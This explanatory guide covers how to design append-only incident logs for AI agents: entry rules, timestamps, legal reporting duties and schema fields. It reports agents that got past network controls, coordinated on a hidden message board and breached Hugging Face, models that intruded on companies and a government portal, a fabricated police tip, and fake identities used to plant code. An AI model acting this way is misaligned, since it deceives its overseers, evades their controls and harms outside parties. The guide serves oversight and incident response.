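# Append-only incident logs for AI agents: what to record, how to grade severity, and whether git history can serve as the audit trail

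## What an agent incident log is for

An agent incident log is a structured record of times when a deployed AI agent caused harm, nearly caused harm, or did something it had no authority to do. Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry have similar reporting systems for accidents and near misses. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that AI agents need an equivalent, because investigators use such records both to explain single cases and to find patterns across many. A log is append-only if people may add entries but may never change or remove them. Whoever sets one up has to decide which events to record, how to grade them, how to correct mistakes without erasing them, and where to store the log. Git, a version control system, is the obvious candidate for storage because most agent teams already keep their code in it.

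### Agents, incidents and near misses

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* similarly describes agents as perceiving and acting on their environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed and adapting to changing inputs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, and from conventional software, which needs exact instructions. An agent acts on the world directly and can work from vague instructions, so it can do damage before any human has read its output, and nobody can work out what it did from the instructions alone.

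For incidents the starting point is Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, an OECD paper. They define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Four groups of harm count:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
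- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment, where "property" takes in financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation

An AI hazard has the same definition, except that the harm has not happened but could plausibly result from the event or circumstance. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards, but the hazard category is broader, since a badly designed system can be a hazard for months without anything happening.

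An operator's own log needs a somewhat broader notion of incident than the OECD's. An agent that reads a confidential database without permission may harm nobody, yet the people who run it will want to know. In what follows, an incident is an event in which an agent's use or malfunction led to harm, or to an action outside its authority that the log's rules count as an incident. A near miss is an event that could plausibly have become a harmful incident, except that someone or something stopped it or it happened to do no harm. (Laws that oblige companies to report "serious" incidents set a much higher bar.)

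Judging by the public record, a log that recorded only actual harm would miss most of the cases from which someone might learn how agents fail. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 487 publicly disclosed events that involved agents. A generative AI agent itself acted in 336 of them, and only 81 of those 336 (24%) involved realised harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that this figure does not measure how often deployed agents do damage, because the catalogue includes many research demonstrations and vulnerability disclosures.

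### An invented case

The following case is invented, and later examples return to it. A company has a staging database, where its engineers try things out, and a production database, which holds real customers' records.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March 2026 | An agent receives the task of removing test records from the staging database. |
| 14:02 | The agent uses a credential that also opens production, and deletes 1,240 customer records. |
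| 14:09 | The agent reports success. |
| 14:12 | The agent commits its clean-up script to git, which means that it saves the script as part of a new state of the team's repository. |
| 16:40 | An engineer notices that records are missing. |
| 16:52 | The engineer opens an entry in the incident log. |
| 18:15 | By now a backup has restored 1,228 records. The other 12, which are newer, remain lost. |
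| 5 March 2026 | A review finds that 3 of the 12 were payment instructions, so payments did not go out. |

This is an incident under both the OECD's definition and the log's. The deletion directly harmed property, and the missed payments were indirect financial harm. If the production database had rejected the credential at 14:02, this would have been a near miss. On 2 March, when the credential was in place but no agent had started work, there was a hazard but no event to record.

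### Four records that people confuse

Much of the confusion comes from the word "log", which *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) applies to any record that the use of an AI system generates, from prompts and tool calls to terminal output and timestamps. These are activity records, also known as traces. Machines write them continuously, before anyone knows whether something has gone wrong. According to Ezell and colleagues, a full activity record holds every input and output of the agent and its separate components, including the web pages the agent read and its written reasoning. In the invented case, it would contain the original instruction, the deletion command, the database's reply and the success message, but nothing would distinguish them from the many harmless lines around them.

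People write the incident log, or at least review what goes into it, and it is tiny compared with the transcripts. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched stored transcripts of its security tests and found three incidents in which a model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) gives the number of test runs searched as 141,006, or about 47,000 for each incident. Anthropic found the incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar breach. According to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*, neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations had detected the activity at the time, so an incident log would not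 have included it until someone searched the transcripts for this kind of breach.

An entry is everything the incident log holds about one incident. In the invented case, it consists of the engineer's first note at 16:52, a later note about the backup, and the finding of 5 March. The entry refers to the activity records as evidence and does not copy them.

A report to an authority is an extract for outsiders, who decide what it includes. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a common form with 29 criteria, of which seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date of the incident and the name and version of the AI system are optional. That makes sense for a form that anyone may fill in, including a customer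 who doesn't know what software was involved, but an internal log without those details would be nearly useless.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) classifies incident reporting schemes along seven dimensions, including the policy goal, who sends and receives reports, whether harm must have occurred, whether anyone enforces the duty to report, and whether reporters can stay anonymous. The same incident may therefore lead to different reports under different schemes, or not be reported at all.

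Keeping the log separate from the report also improves security. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) distinguishes the evidence an organisation must keep to reconstruct an incident from the information it ends up disclosing. The paper describes an attacker who targets a system purely because its operator must report incidents, hoping the report will reveal trade secrets. A company that sends its raw log to a regulator makes that attack easy.

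The post-incident review comes last, once the immediate trouble is over, to establish what happened and why. Sometimes outsiders do it. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine-learning models, three researchers spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises trying to form an independent view of the agents' behaviour. Their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI released its own technical report the same week (Axios, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

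Reviews can overturn the first account of an incident. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which checks press stories about agents against more detailed sources, mentions a headline saying that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Such reversals were rare in that collection, where two cases conflicted with their sources and 244 passed verification. Smaller revisions are probably much more common. In the invented case, the evening's count of 12 lost records was correct, but nobody knew until 5 March that three of them mattered more than the rest.

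### Who reads the log

The engineer who opens the entry at 16:52 is also its first reader. Engineers need enough detail to stop the damage and later fix the cause: which credential the agent used, whether any agent can still use it, and where to look in the activity records. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) lists detailed trajectories, exceptions and the state of the environment as the evidence developers need. The people who run the system day to day need a shorter account of current risk signals and whether anyone has escalated the problem. Managers also need a short account, covering whether the incident is over, who was harmed, and whether the same thing has happened before, which only the log as a whole can show.

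Auditors come later and are less interested in the deletion itself. According to Shi and DiFranzo, they look for provenance, permissions, the policy version in force at the time, and the decisions people made. In the invented case, an auditor would ask who had allowed a staging task to run with a production credential, and whether anyone had edited the entry since 3 March.

Investigators need more material than an incident log can contain, so they use a good log mainly as an index, to work out what to ask for. Ezell and colleagues list three kinds of material that help identify causes: activity records, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. METR, one of the organisations behind the outside review at OpenAI, wants investigators to have more access than that. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports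 that METR wants them to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

Some people, such as the customers whose payments did not go out, will probably never see the log. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that these third parties may need only the action that involved them, the authority behind it, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to have the matter put right. A single record rarely suits all these audiences, because a full trace exposes private data and a short summary may leave out the fact a customer needs to object. Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each role its own view and tying every view to the same action identifier and source record.

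They also caution that a log is at most evidence in an accountability process, where somebody has the power to question, judge and require a correction. Of the 63 public papers and documents on agent systems they surveyed, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, 2 showed arrangements for recovery, and 1 showed a way for people to contest an action. They chose the sample for its technical detail and could see only what developers had published, so private practice may be better. Still, the large imbalance suggests that many teams build a log before deciding who will act on it.

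### Words for what a log can guarantee

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for authorised parties to be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent did. To do this, they need records made by people and machines, and they need to be able to trust that those records have not changed. Five terms help distinguish the possible guarantees that a record is unchanged.

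The **append-only** rule allows new entries and forbids changing or deleting existing ones. When the reviewer adds a note about the three payment instructions on 5 March, the earlier note, which mentions only 12 lost records, stays above it. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a study of the public logs that list websites' security certificates, gives a test that compares two snapshots of the log. Every entry in the older snapshot must also be in the newer one. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that most agents write their activity records to a simple text file that a malicious tool can overwrite, although Linux has long had a file setting that permits only additions. An administrator can still switch that setting off, edit the file and switch it on again.

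A **hash** is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change. SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba and "Hello" into 64 characters that begin 185f8db3. A hash can also serve as evidence of a text without revealing it. In the scheme of *Accountability of Things* (2023), a smart device sends another party only the hash of each log record, and that party learns when the record was made but not what it contains.

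A **tamper-evident** log lets a reader detect changes, even if nothing prevents them. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025), an auditor recomputes a tag from the stored records and compares it with the original tag. If someone at the company had changed "12 records lost" to "0 records lost", the two tags would not match, unless that person could also replace the original tag.

**Integrity** means that the records present are the ones originally written. In the invented case, the entry has integrity if the engineer's 16:52 note is still word for word what it was at 16:52. An entry can have integrity and still be wrong, as it would be if the engineer had written that a colleague deleted the records by hand.

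**Completeness** means that everything that should be in the log is in it. This is much harder to establish, because an entry that nobody wrote has no hash to check. Pustozerova and colleagues treat the completeness of incident reports as an open research problem, partly because a compromised agent may manipulate its own records, and partly because an attacker who knows the reporting rules can design an attack that evades them. A log can also be incomplete without malice. If the engineer had not noticed the missing records at 16:40, the only account of the afternoon would have been the agent's own, from 14:09, which reported that the clean-up had succeeded.

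## Deciding which events get an entry

Without a written rule, the contents of an incident log depend on who is on duty. If one engineer records every refused command and another records only events serious enough to draw a customer complaint, nobody can tell after a year whether things have got better or worse. Public catalogues of agent incidents show how much the count depends on the rule. Kumar and colleagues' registry holds 487 events. The Orca AI Incident Archive, an open database described in Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026), held 354 records on 23 September 2026, but only 127 involved confirmed harm, and 70 were policy developments. The security company Manifold counts only harmful actions that an agent's operator did not intend, and lists 59.

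### A rule that staff can apply

The rule below covers five kinds of event. Staff go down the table and stop at the first row that fits.

| Event | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | Someone lost data, money, service, health or rights, and an agent's action contributed to the loss | Open an entry |
| Action outside authority | The agent did something that its task, instructions or permissions did not cover, even if no damage followed | Open an entry |
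| Near miss | Harm was plausible, and a person, a control or luck prevented it | Open an entry |
| Blocked attempt | A control refused an action that would have done little or no harm | Let software count it. Open an entry if the agent then tries another route, if refusals suddenly multiply, or if the target was a monitoring system or belonged to an outsider |
| Unexplained anomaly | Something looks wrong and nobody on duty knows why | Open a provisional entry if nobody has explained it within a fixed time, such as an hour |

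Entries for events that caused harm are the easiest to justify, because they are few and managers, insurers and customers will ask about the events anyway. The main risk is that an opposing party in a lawsuit may obtain the entry. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege. Privilege may protect an analysis of causes, but it is a poor reason to delay the first factual note.

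For actions outside authority, a log can draw on the definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA. "Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for the most capable AI systems. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. This definition covers implicit as well as explicit limits and doesn't require harm to an outsider, so it is wider than those of Ezell and colleagues and the OECD, which both require harm.

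An operator's log should include actions that an attacker caused, for example by planting text that the agent read and obeyed (a prompt injection). The agencies' official definition excludes these actions because it treats them as "instructed". TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of a security vendor, calls this exclusion a blind spot. The exclusion is also hard to apply, because an entry rule has to rely on what people can see in the first hour, and the person opening an entry rarely knows yet whether an attacker was involved.

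Recording unauthorised actions brings in cases that nobody would otherwise notice because no victim complains, but somebody must first write down what each agent is allowed to do. When those rules don't cover an action, staff can treat it as unauthorised if the owner of the affected system would have refused permission. For example, an owner would usually let an agent reformat a file nobody mentioned, but would not let it open the payroll folder.

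Near misses teach lessons without the harm of a full incident, because they show which safeguard worked and how close it came to failing. van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real classify near misses in cybersecurity by whether a human or a system intervened and whether the intervention was active or passive. For agents, an engineer who cancels a deletion halfway is an active human intervention, and a permission check that refuses the deletion is an active system intervention. An approval request that nobody gets round to answering is a passive human intervention, and a password that happened to expire beforehand is a passive system intervention. The last two near misses deserve more attention, although the outcome was the same, because a company can't rely on an unanswered request or an expired password to prevent harm again, as it can with a permission check.

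People can stretch the word "plausible" in the definition of a near miss to cover almost anything. One simple check is to require a sentence naming the harm that would have followed. If nobody can write that sentence, the event is classed as a blocked attempt rather than a near miss.

Giving every blocked attempt an entry would flood the log with trivial ones. Suppose a company runs 500 agent tasks a day and one in twenty meets a refusal, perhaps because the agent asked for a web page that is not on the approved list. That makes 25 refusals a day and over 9,000 a year. At ten minutes an entry, writing them up would take more than four hours a day, and the few entries that mattered would be hard to find. The activity records already contain the refusals, so software can count them and people can review the exceptions.

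The exceptions matter, especially an agent that looks for a way around a refusal. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent tried to reach the internet on 9 July 2026, was blocked by OpenAI's network controls, and then bypassed them.

Anomalies need their own row because the other four apply only when somebody already knows roughly what happened. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* describes a test at the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented fake identities to win over the project's maintainer. The institute's monitoring detected only unusual data leaving a test system, and the team contained the incident within an hour. Most anomalies will turn out to be harmless, so this row will regularly produce entries that end with a note such as "scheduled backup, no incident". That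 is tolerable if opening and closing an entry takes two minutes.

The invented case fits the first row because the company and its customers lost data when the agent deleted records. It would have fitted the second row even if the backup had restored all 1,240 records. But at 16:40 the engineer knew only that records were missing, and might have suspected a faulty disk or a colleague. Under the anomaly row, the missing records are enough to open an entry before anyone establishes that an agent was responsible.

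Small changes to the example would move it to a lower row of the table. If production had rejected the credential, the near miss would still get an entry, because the sentence naming the harm is easy to write. If the agent had tried to read a staging database table it had no access to, then carried on with its task, software would only have added one to that week's count of refusals. A credential with too much access, by itself, belongs on the list of security faults to fix.

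### Who opens an entry, and how soon

Anyone who notices an event should be able to open an entry, including engineers, contractors, customer support staff, and the person whose mistake caused it. Monitoring software can open a draft if a person reviews it. An agent can also report itself, but someone must check its account. People outside the company need a way to report events too, and NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a channel for reports from affected third parties. If only a security team can open entries, the operator will hear only about events that staff already recognise as security matters.

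The first note should follow within the hour, and it only needs to record what someone saw, when, and which system was involved. The engineer in the invented case took 12 minutes. People put off writing because they want to be certain, but an early mistake does little damage in an append-only log, since a later note can correct it and both remain visible.

People also put off writing entries because they are afraid. Whoever gave the clean-up agent a credential with access to production is probably both the person best placed to explain what went wrong and the one with the most to lose from an entry. Civil aviation has dealt with this problem for decades, and Regulation (EU) No 376/2014, the European Union's law on reporting aviation occurrences, is a useful model. Pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and certain others must report events on a fixed list within 72 hours of becoming aware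 of them, and the organisation then has another 72 hours to pass these reports to the authority. People can voluntarily report anything else they regard as a danger, through a separate channel.

The regulation bars employers from penalising staff because of what a report contains, whether they wrote the report or are named in it. National databases of occurrences hold no personal details. The law calls the underlying principle a "just culture", in which people are not punished for actions or decisions that fit their training and experience, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts remain punishable. Each organisation must consult staff representatives and then adopt internal rules that explain how it will apply this principle.

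A company can copy most of that in a one-page policy. It can promise that opening an entry will never count against anyone, state the exceptions in advance, and leave names out of the version of the log that circulates widely. But the policy won't have the force of law. An airline breaks a regulation if it punishes a mechanic for reporting, while a software company that punishes an engineer may only be breaking its own promise. Staff will judge the policy by what happens to the first person who reports an embarrassing mistake.

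Aviation rules also require organisations to follow up on reports. An organisation that identifies a safety risk must send the authority preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months. Without a similar commitment, engineers soon learn that nobody acts on their entries and stop writing them.

### What OpenAI saw before the attack on Hugging Face

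The strongest evidence for recording early signals comes from the agents that attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI was testing models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. OpenAI described in its August technical report what its staff had noticed in the preceding weeks.

| Date (2026) | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
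| Around 26 May | An internal team observed an agent using an improvised message board, on which agents left notes for one another, and instances of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's account mentions no escalation |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a security evaluation whose agents were using the message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
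| 5 July | A second alert followed an outage. Responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the server that supplies software packages | Staff took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and restricted what agents could request |
| 7 July | No new signal | Security evaluations resumed |

On 8 July agents built a new message board by a different method, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems, still without OpenAI's knowledge. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, after a further alert.

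One OpenAI team knew in late May that the company's models were reaching the open internet, though The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI "knew in late May". That team saw the message board in May and responders saw it in June, but according to the technical report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware in early July that the board existed, or of what communication between the agents might mean. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also describes warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

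An incident log is meant to close this gap between what somebody in a company knows and what the people in charge know. Under the rule above, the forbidden internet access in May was an action outside authority and would have had an entry the same day, as would the activity of 27 June. A responder who searched the log for "message board" on 5 July would have found both entries, six weeks and one week old, and would have had reason to ask why agents kept returning to the message board before anyone restarted the evaluations.

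It is less clear that entries would have prevented the attack. The staff who let the evaluation continue on 27 June knew the facts and judged them not serious enough. A log does not correct a bad judgement, though it lets a second person see it. Signals are also easier to pick out in hindsight, and the report does not show how many other odd events OpenAI's staff looked into that spring without finding a problem.

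OpenAI concluded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It also observed that agents' behaviour does not always fit existing categories of safety or security incident, which may explain why nobody treated agents passing notes as an incident. The company is now drawing up escalation triggers tied to severity levels. These include attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and circumvention of a third party's security controls, whether or not they cause harm.

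OpenAI now also expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an urgent alert about it is false. On 27 June, the default was to continue. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but this is a retrospective assessment of its own system. An operator with a smaller team may not be able to check an alert within 30 minutes, but it can apply the same default to its log by recording any anomaly unless someone can explain it.

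### Occurrence, discovery and notification

An unusual amount of information about OpenAI's case became public afterwards. Manifold Security's Agent Incident Ledger gives a less detailed picture of other incidents. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that by 30 October 2026 the ledger held 59 publicly reported incidents, dating from July 2025 to September 2026. Half of the disclosures came more than about 70 days after the agent's first action. By Manifold's count, a security control caught 11 of the 59.

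The ledger also tracks what companies left out. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version of the agents involved. Manifold found that companies didn't fully disclose 92% of the details of how the agents were set up, such as system prompts and reasoning settings. Someone reading about another company's incident usually can't tell whether their own agents have the same weakness.

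Manifold sells AI security, so it benefits from a gloomy picture. The way its ledger was compiled also biases the figures, though not all in the same direction. Companies seldom announce attempts that their controls stopped, so 11 in 59 probably understates how often controls work. But the 70-day figure for the disclosure delay may be too low, because it leaves out incidents that companies have yet to disclose, some of which have already waited longer than that. Technology executives quoted by IT Brew disagreed less about the length of the delay than about what should determine it. One called 70 days far too long but accepted that a company needs time to fix its weaknesses before describing them publicly.

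A single figure for delay also does not show where the time went. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching Australian government spending on medicines got around access restrictions on a government portal and reached files that were not public. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the access happened on 18 June, and Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare portal, was notified 84 days later, on 10 September.

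Those two dates could reflect a failure of either detection or notification. If OpenAI discovered the access on 9 September, it notified the agency promptly, but its monitoring had missed the event for twelve weeks. If it discovered the access on 19 June, its monitoring worked, but someone withheld the news for twelve weeks. Better detection would address the first failure, and a rule about who must be told would address the second. Only a separate date of discovery can distinguish the two. Lawyers will want that date as well. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* identifies "Who knew, and when?" as the question most likely to matter after an incident.

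An entry should therefore hold at least three times: when the event occurred, when someone discovered it, and when the operator notified each affected party. In another example, reported by TechRadar, the whole delay came before discovery. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody detected it for 72 days. In the invented case, the event occurred at 14:02 and someone discovered it at 16:40, but the timeline has no record of anyone telling the customers about their payments. The entry should include an empty field for the notification time so that a manager can see that the customers still need to be told.

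### When the law requires a report

Discovery also matters because most legal deadlines run from it. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated authority, from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge between companies, researchers and governments. Four sets of AI rules in Europe and the United States now cover incident reporting.

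| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | In application |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days after becoming aware of a serious incident; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | With the high-risk rules: 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
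| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | First report within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary code; the duty behind it, in Article 55 of the AI Act, dates from 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
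| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours, counted from the developer's knowledge of a safety incident | 1 January 2027 |

In July 2026, the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the European high-risk rules, which would otherwise have begun to apply in August 2026.

These thresholds are high. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. SB 53 is narrower. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially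 increased catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it does not count.

Neither definition would have covered the signals OpenAI's staff saw in May. Even the attack may partly fall outside the European rules. The Next Web points out that the duties in Article 55 begin when a company places a model on the market, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal one OpenAI never intended to release. A company that logged only events meeting a statutory definition would have an almost empty log and no record of how its incidents began.

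Reporting near misses and lesser incidents is voluntary. National Law Review reports that NIST, NSA and CISA ask companies to share such information with two US government centres after making any mandatory reports. The agencies also ask companies to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties whose systems it used only to reach others.

Businesses that use agents without developing them have fewer AI-specific duties. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 26 of the AI Act will require a deployer that identifies a serious incident in a high-risk system to inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. Older laws may affect these businesses sooner. The company in the invented case is not a frontier developer, and an agent cleaning up a database is unlikely to be a high-risk system. But if the deleted records concerned people in the EU, the General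 Data Protection Regulation probably applies, and accidental loss of personal data counts as a breach under it. The company must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

That deadline falls at 16:40 on 6 March, counting from the engineer's discovery at 16:40 on 3 March. The review found the three missing payment instructions on 5 March, which left the company about a day to reconsider whether losing 12 records was trivial. If the entry had recorded only the date of the review, the company might have believed it had until 8 March.

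## What each entry contains

Some facts about an incident are quick to record on the day but almost impossible to recover a year later. When Kumar and colleagues catalogued their 487 public cases, they could not establish in any of them which tools the agent had access to. In 390 cases the sources did not describe how safeguards had performed, and too few covered the agent's authority for the researchers to analyse it. The operators probably knew many of these things at the time. But an operator whose own log has the same gaps will know little more than an outsider once staff have changed jobs and the activity records have expired.

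An incident log needs a schema, a list of named fields with a rule for what each may hold. Standards bodies are already writing schemas for reports to outsiders. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026), a European specification, defines a machine-readable record with 30 fields and draws on the OECD's work. It covers severity, affected parties and level of autonomy, but has only one date field, for when the incident first occurred, and no separate field for the agent's tools. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, also builds on the OECD framework and, according to NIST, aims for a "minimally sufficient" set of data for a report. An internal log needs more data because its readers have to repair the agent.

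### What two research groups would record

Ezell and colleagues divide each of their three kinds of material into what belongs in an incident report and what a developer should keep and show to investigators on request.

| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | A redacted log, or the parts that reveal nothing sensitive | Every input and output of the model and the other components, with times and with identifiers for users, sessions and components |
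| System documentation and access | Links to public documentation, the exact model and system version, and harmless run settings such as the random seed | Training and evaluation details, a change log for each version and, if the incident is severe enough, the agent's code or access to the model itself |
| Tool information | Each tool's name and version, what it lets the agent do, what it gives access to, and what it collects about users | What the agent did or tried to do with the tool, what came back, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

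Their case study shows what can't be determined without the information in the right-hand column. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories showed that Copilot's filters had let the email through, but not whether the model had failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's or had distinguished them and complied anyway. Those two failures probably need different repairs, and Microsoft's activity logs might have shown which one occurred.

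Pustozerova and colleagues collected the views of 23 experts and arrived at 17 elements. They concentrate on attacks, and so they add several things that matter when someone has tampered with an agent or its surroundings:

- what the agent read from its memory and wrote to it, since an attacker can plant an instruction there that takes effect much later
- the delegation chain, meaning every person and agent that passed the task along
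- trust boundaries, the points where data or instructions pass between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust
- the messages that agents exchanged, and which agents actually took part

The most useful idea in the list by Pustozerova and colleagues is to record what an agent's design allowed separately from what happened during the incident. The list has one element for the autonomy the agent could have and another for the autonomy it exercised, and it splits tools and the arrangement of agents the same way. Pustozerova and colleagues compare this with Android apps, which often request more permissions than they use.

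Neither group has tested its list in a working log. Pustozerova and colleagues call theirs preliminary, and the experts contributed only within their own fields. One listed element, the authentication tokens that the agent used, would be dangerous to copy into an incident log, because a token may still work and dozens of people may read the log. An entry should name the account and leave out the token. Both lists also focus on the agent and omit the response, such as who noticed the problem and what they did to stop it.

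Most of the information the two groups want belongs in the activity records. An entry should have a separate field for a fact if a reader needs it to make a decision, find the right evidence, or compare incidents.

### Fields for the record and its times

Each addition to an entry is a log event, a separate record with its own author and time. The first log event contains every field in the three tables below. The author must give a real answer immediately for fields marked "at opening". Fields marked "by closing" can start as "unknown", but somebody must find the answer, or explain why nobody can, before the entry closes.

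| Field | Type | Required | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `schema_version` | Text | At opening | Which edition of the field list applies? |
| `incident_id` | Text, never reused | At opening | Which incident is this? |
| `event_number` | Whole number | At opening | Where does this log event come in the entry? |
| `event_type` | Fixed list | At opening | Does this open the entry or add to it? |
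| `status` | Provisional, open, contained or closed | At opening | How far has the response got? |
| `reason_opened` | Fixed list | At opening | Which row of the entry rule applied? |
| `related_incidents` | List of identifiers | By closing | Is this a duplicate or a repeat? |
| `author` | Staff or system identifier | At opening | Who wrote this? |
| `occurred_at` | UTC time and certainty | By closing | When did it happen? |
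| `detected_at` | UTC time and certainty | At opening | When did somebody notice? |
| `detected_by` | Staff, monitoring, agent or outsider | At opening | Who or what noticed first? |
| `recorded_at` | UTC time, set by software | At opening | When did the log receive this? |

Each entry records its schema version because the field list will change. Old entries in an append-only log can't be converted to the new format, as they could be in an ordinary database, so a reader needs to know which version each one follows.

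Kumar and colleagues merged 115 of their initial 602 candidate records into others that described the same event. An append-only log can't merge entries this way, so if two engineers open entries for one incident, both remain and the `related_incidents` field connects them.

The certainty attached to a time is "known", "estimated" or "unknown". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three options in a reporting template that requires dates but lets the reporter mark them as unknown. Even a known time depends on the clock that recorded it, and Pustozerova and colleagues list inconsistent clocks among the technical problems of reporting on agents, which often run across several machines. If the agent's machine in the invented case ran eight minutes slow, its 14:09 success message would be stamped 14:01, and the agent would seem to have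 reported success before it deleted anything. The log's own software sets the `recorded_at` time, so an author cannot backdate a note by typing an earlier hour.

The template also has an end date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's form includes one without defining it, so it could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. An append-only log doesn't need this field, because it records each stage of the recovery as an event with its own time.

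The `detected_by` field records who or what detected the incident. It takes a second to fill in, and after a year an operator can use it to calculate what share of its incidents people reported and see whether its monitoring is improving. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3%.

### Fields for the agent, its task and its authority

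A dot in a field name means "inside", so `agent.version` is the version recorded in the group of fields about the agent.

| Field | Type | Required | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `agent.id`, `agent.version` | Text | By closing | Which agent was it, and which build? |
| `agent.model`, `agent.model_version` | Text | By closing | Which AI model did it run on? |
| `agent.prompt_version` | Text | By closing | Which standing instructions did it have? |
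| `agent.tools` | List of names and versions | By closing | What could it act with? |
| `agent.acted_as` | Account identifier | By closing | Which account carried out the action? |
| `task.instruction` | Text | By closing | What did somebody ask it to do? |
| `task.delegation_chain` | Ordered list of people and agents | By closing | Who gave the task, and who passed it on? |
| `authority.granted` | List | By closing | What did the task permit? |
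| `authority.available` | List | By closing | What would the systems have let it do? |
| `authority.used` | List | By closing | What did it do? |
| `authority.boundaries_crossed` | List | By closing | Which trust boundaries did it cross? |
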